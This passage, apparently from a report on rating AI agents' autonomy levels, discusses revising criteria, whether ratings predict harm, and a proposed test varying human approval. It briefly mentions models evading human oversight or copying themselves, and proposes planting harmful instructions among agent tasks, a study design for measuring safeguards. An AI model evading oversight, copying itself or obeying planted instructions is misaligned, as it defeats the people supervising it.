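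Revising the criteria makes it harder to compare ratings over time. Engin and Hand cite autism, where changes to the diagnostic thresholds in 1987 and 1994 directly influenced how many people were diagnosed. If a company's agents move up a level just after a revision, its managers won't know whether the agents or the rules have changed. Rating a fixed set of agents under both versions would show how much of the change came from the rules. Engin and Hand also warn that frameworks that change too quickly create uncertainty for everyone who must follow them, so an annual revision is probably better than constant adjustment.

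### Whether the ratings predict harm

Assessors could agree perfectly on autonomy levels that have nothing to do with harm. Caban points out that when researchers test an agent with unrealistic simulated users, the raters may all agree on a distorted picture of the agent. Caban also cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself. Scoring the answers consistently would not reveal whether a model could do either.

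None of the seven cases compared autonomy ratings with later incidents. The closest evidence comes from Onnasch and colleagues, who found that people cope worse with failures of more extensive automation. This supports the idea that the division of control matters, but their 2014 analysis predates today's agents and measured how well people performed, not how much damage the failures caused.

Comparing raw incident counts across autonomy levels could be badly misleading, because companies tend to supervise agents most closely where mistakes would be worst, as ExxonMobil does with its advisory system for well equipment. Suppose 100 closely supervised agents in hospitals cause five serious incidents in a year, while 100 unsupervised agents that tidy documents cause one. The lower autonomy level would appear five times as dangerous because hospital work is riskier than tidying documents.

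A fairer test would run the same agent on the same tasks, with the same tools and permissions, and change only whether a person has to approve its actions. Researchers could plant harmful instructions among the tasks, then count how many harmful actions the agent carried out and measure how much damage each did before someone stopped it. If approval made little difference, perhaps because people approved almost everything, Level 1 agents would not warrant lighter safeguards than Level 3 agents, even if assessors agreed on which agents belonged at each level.
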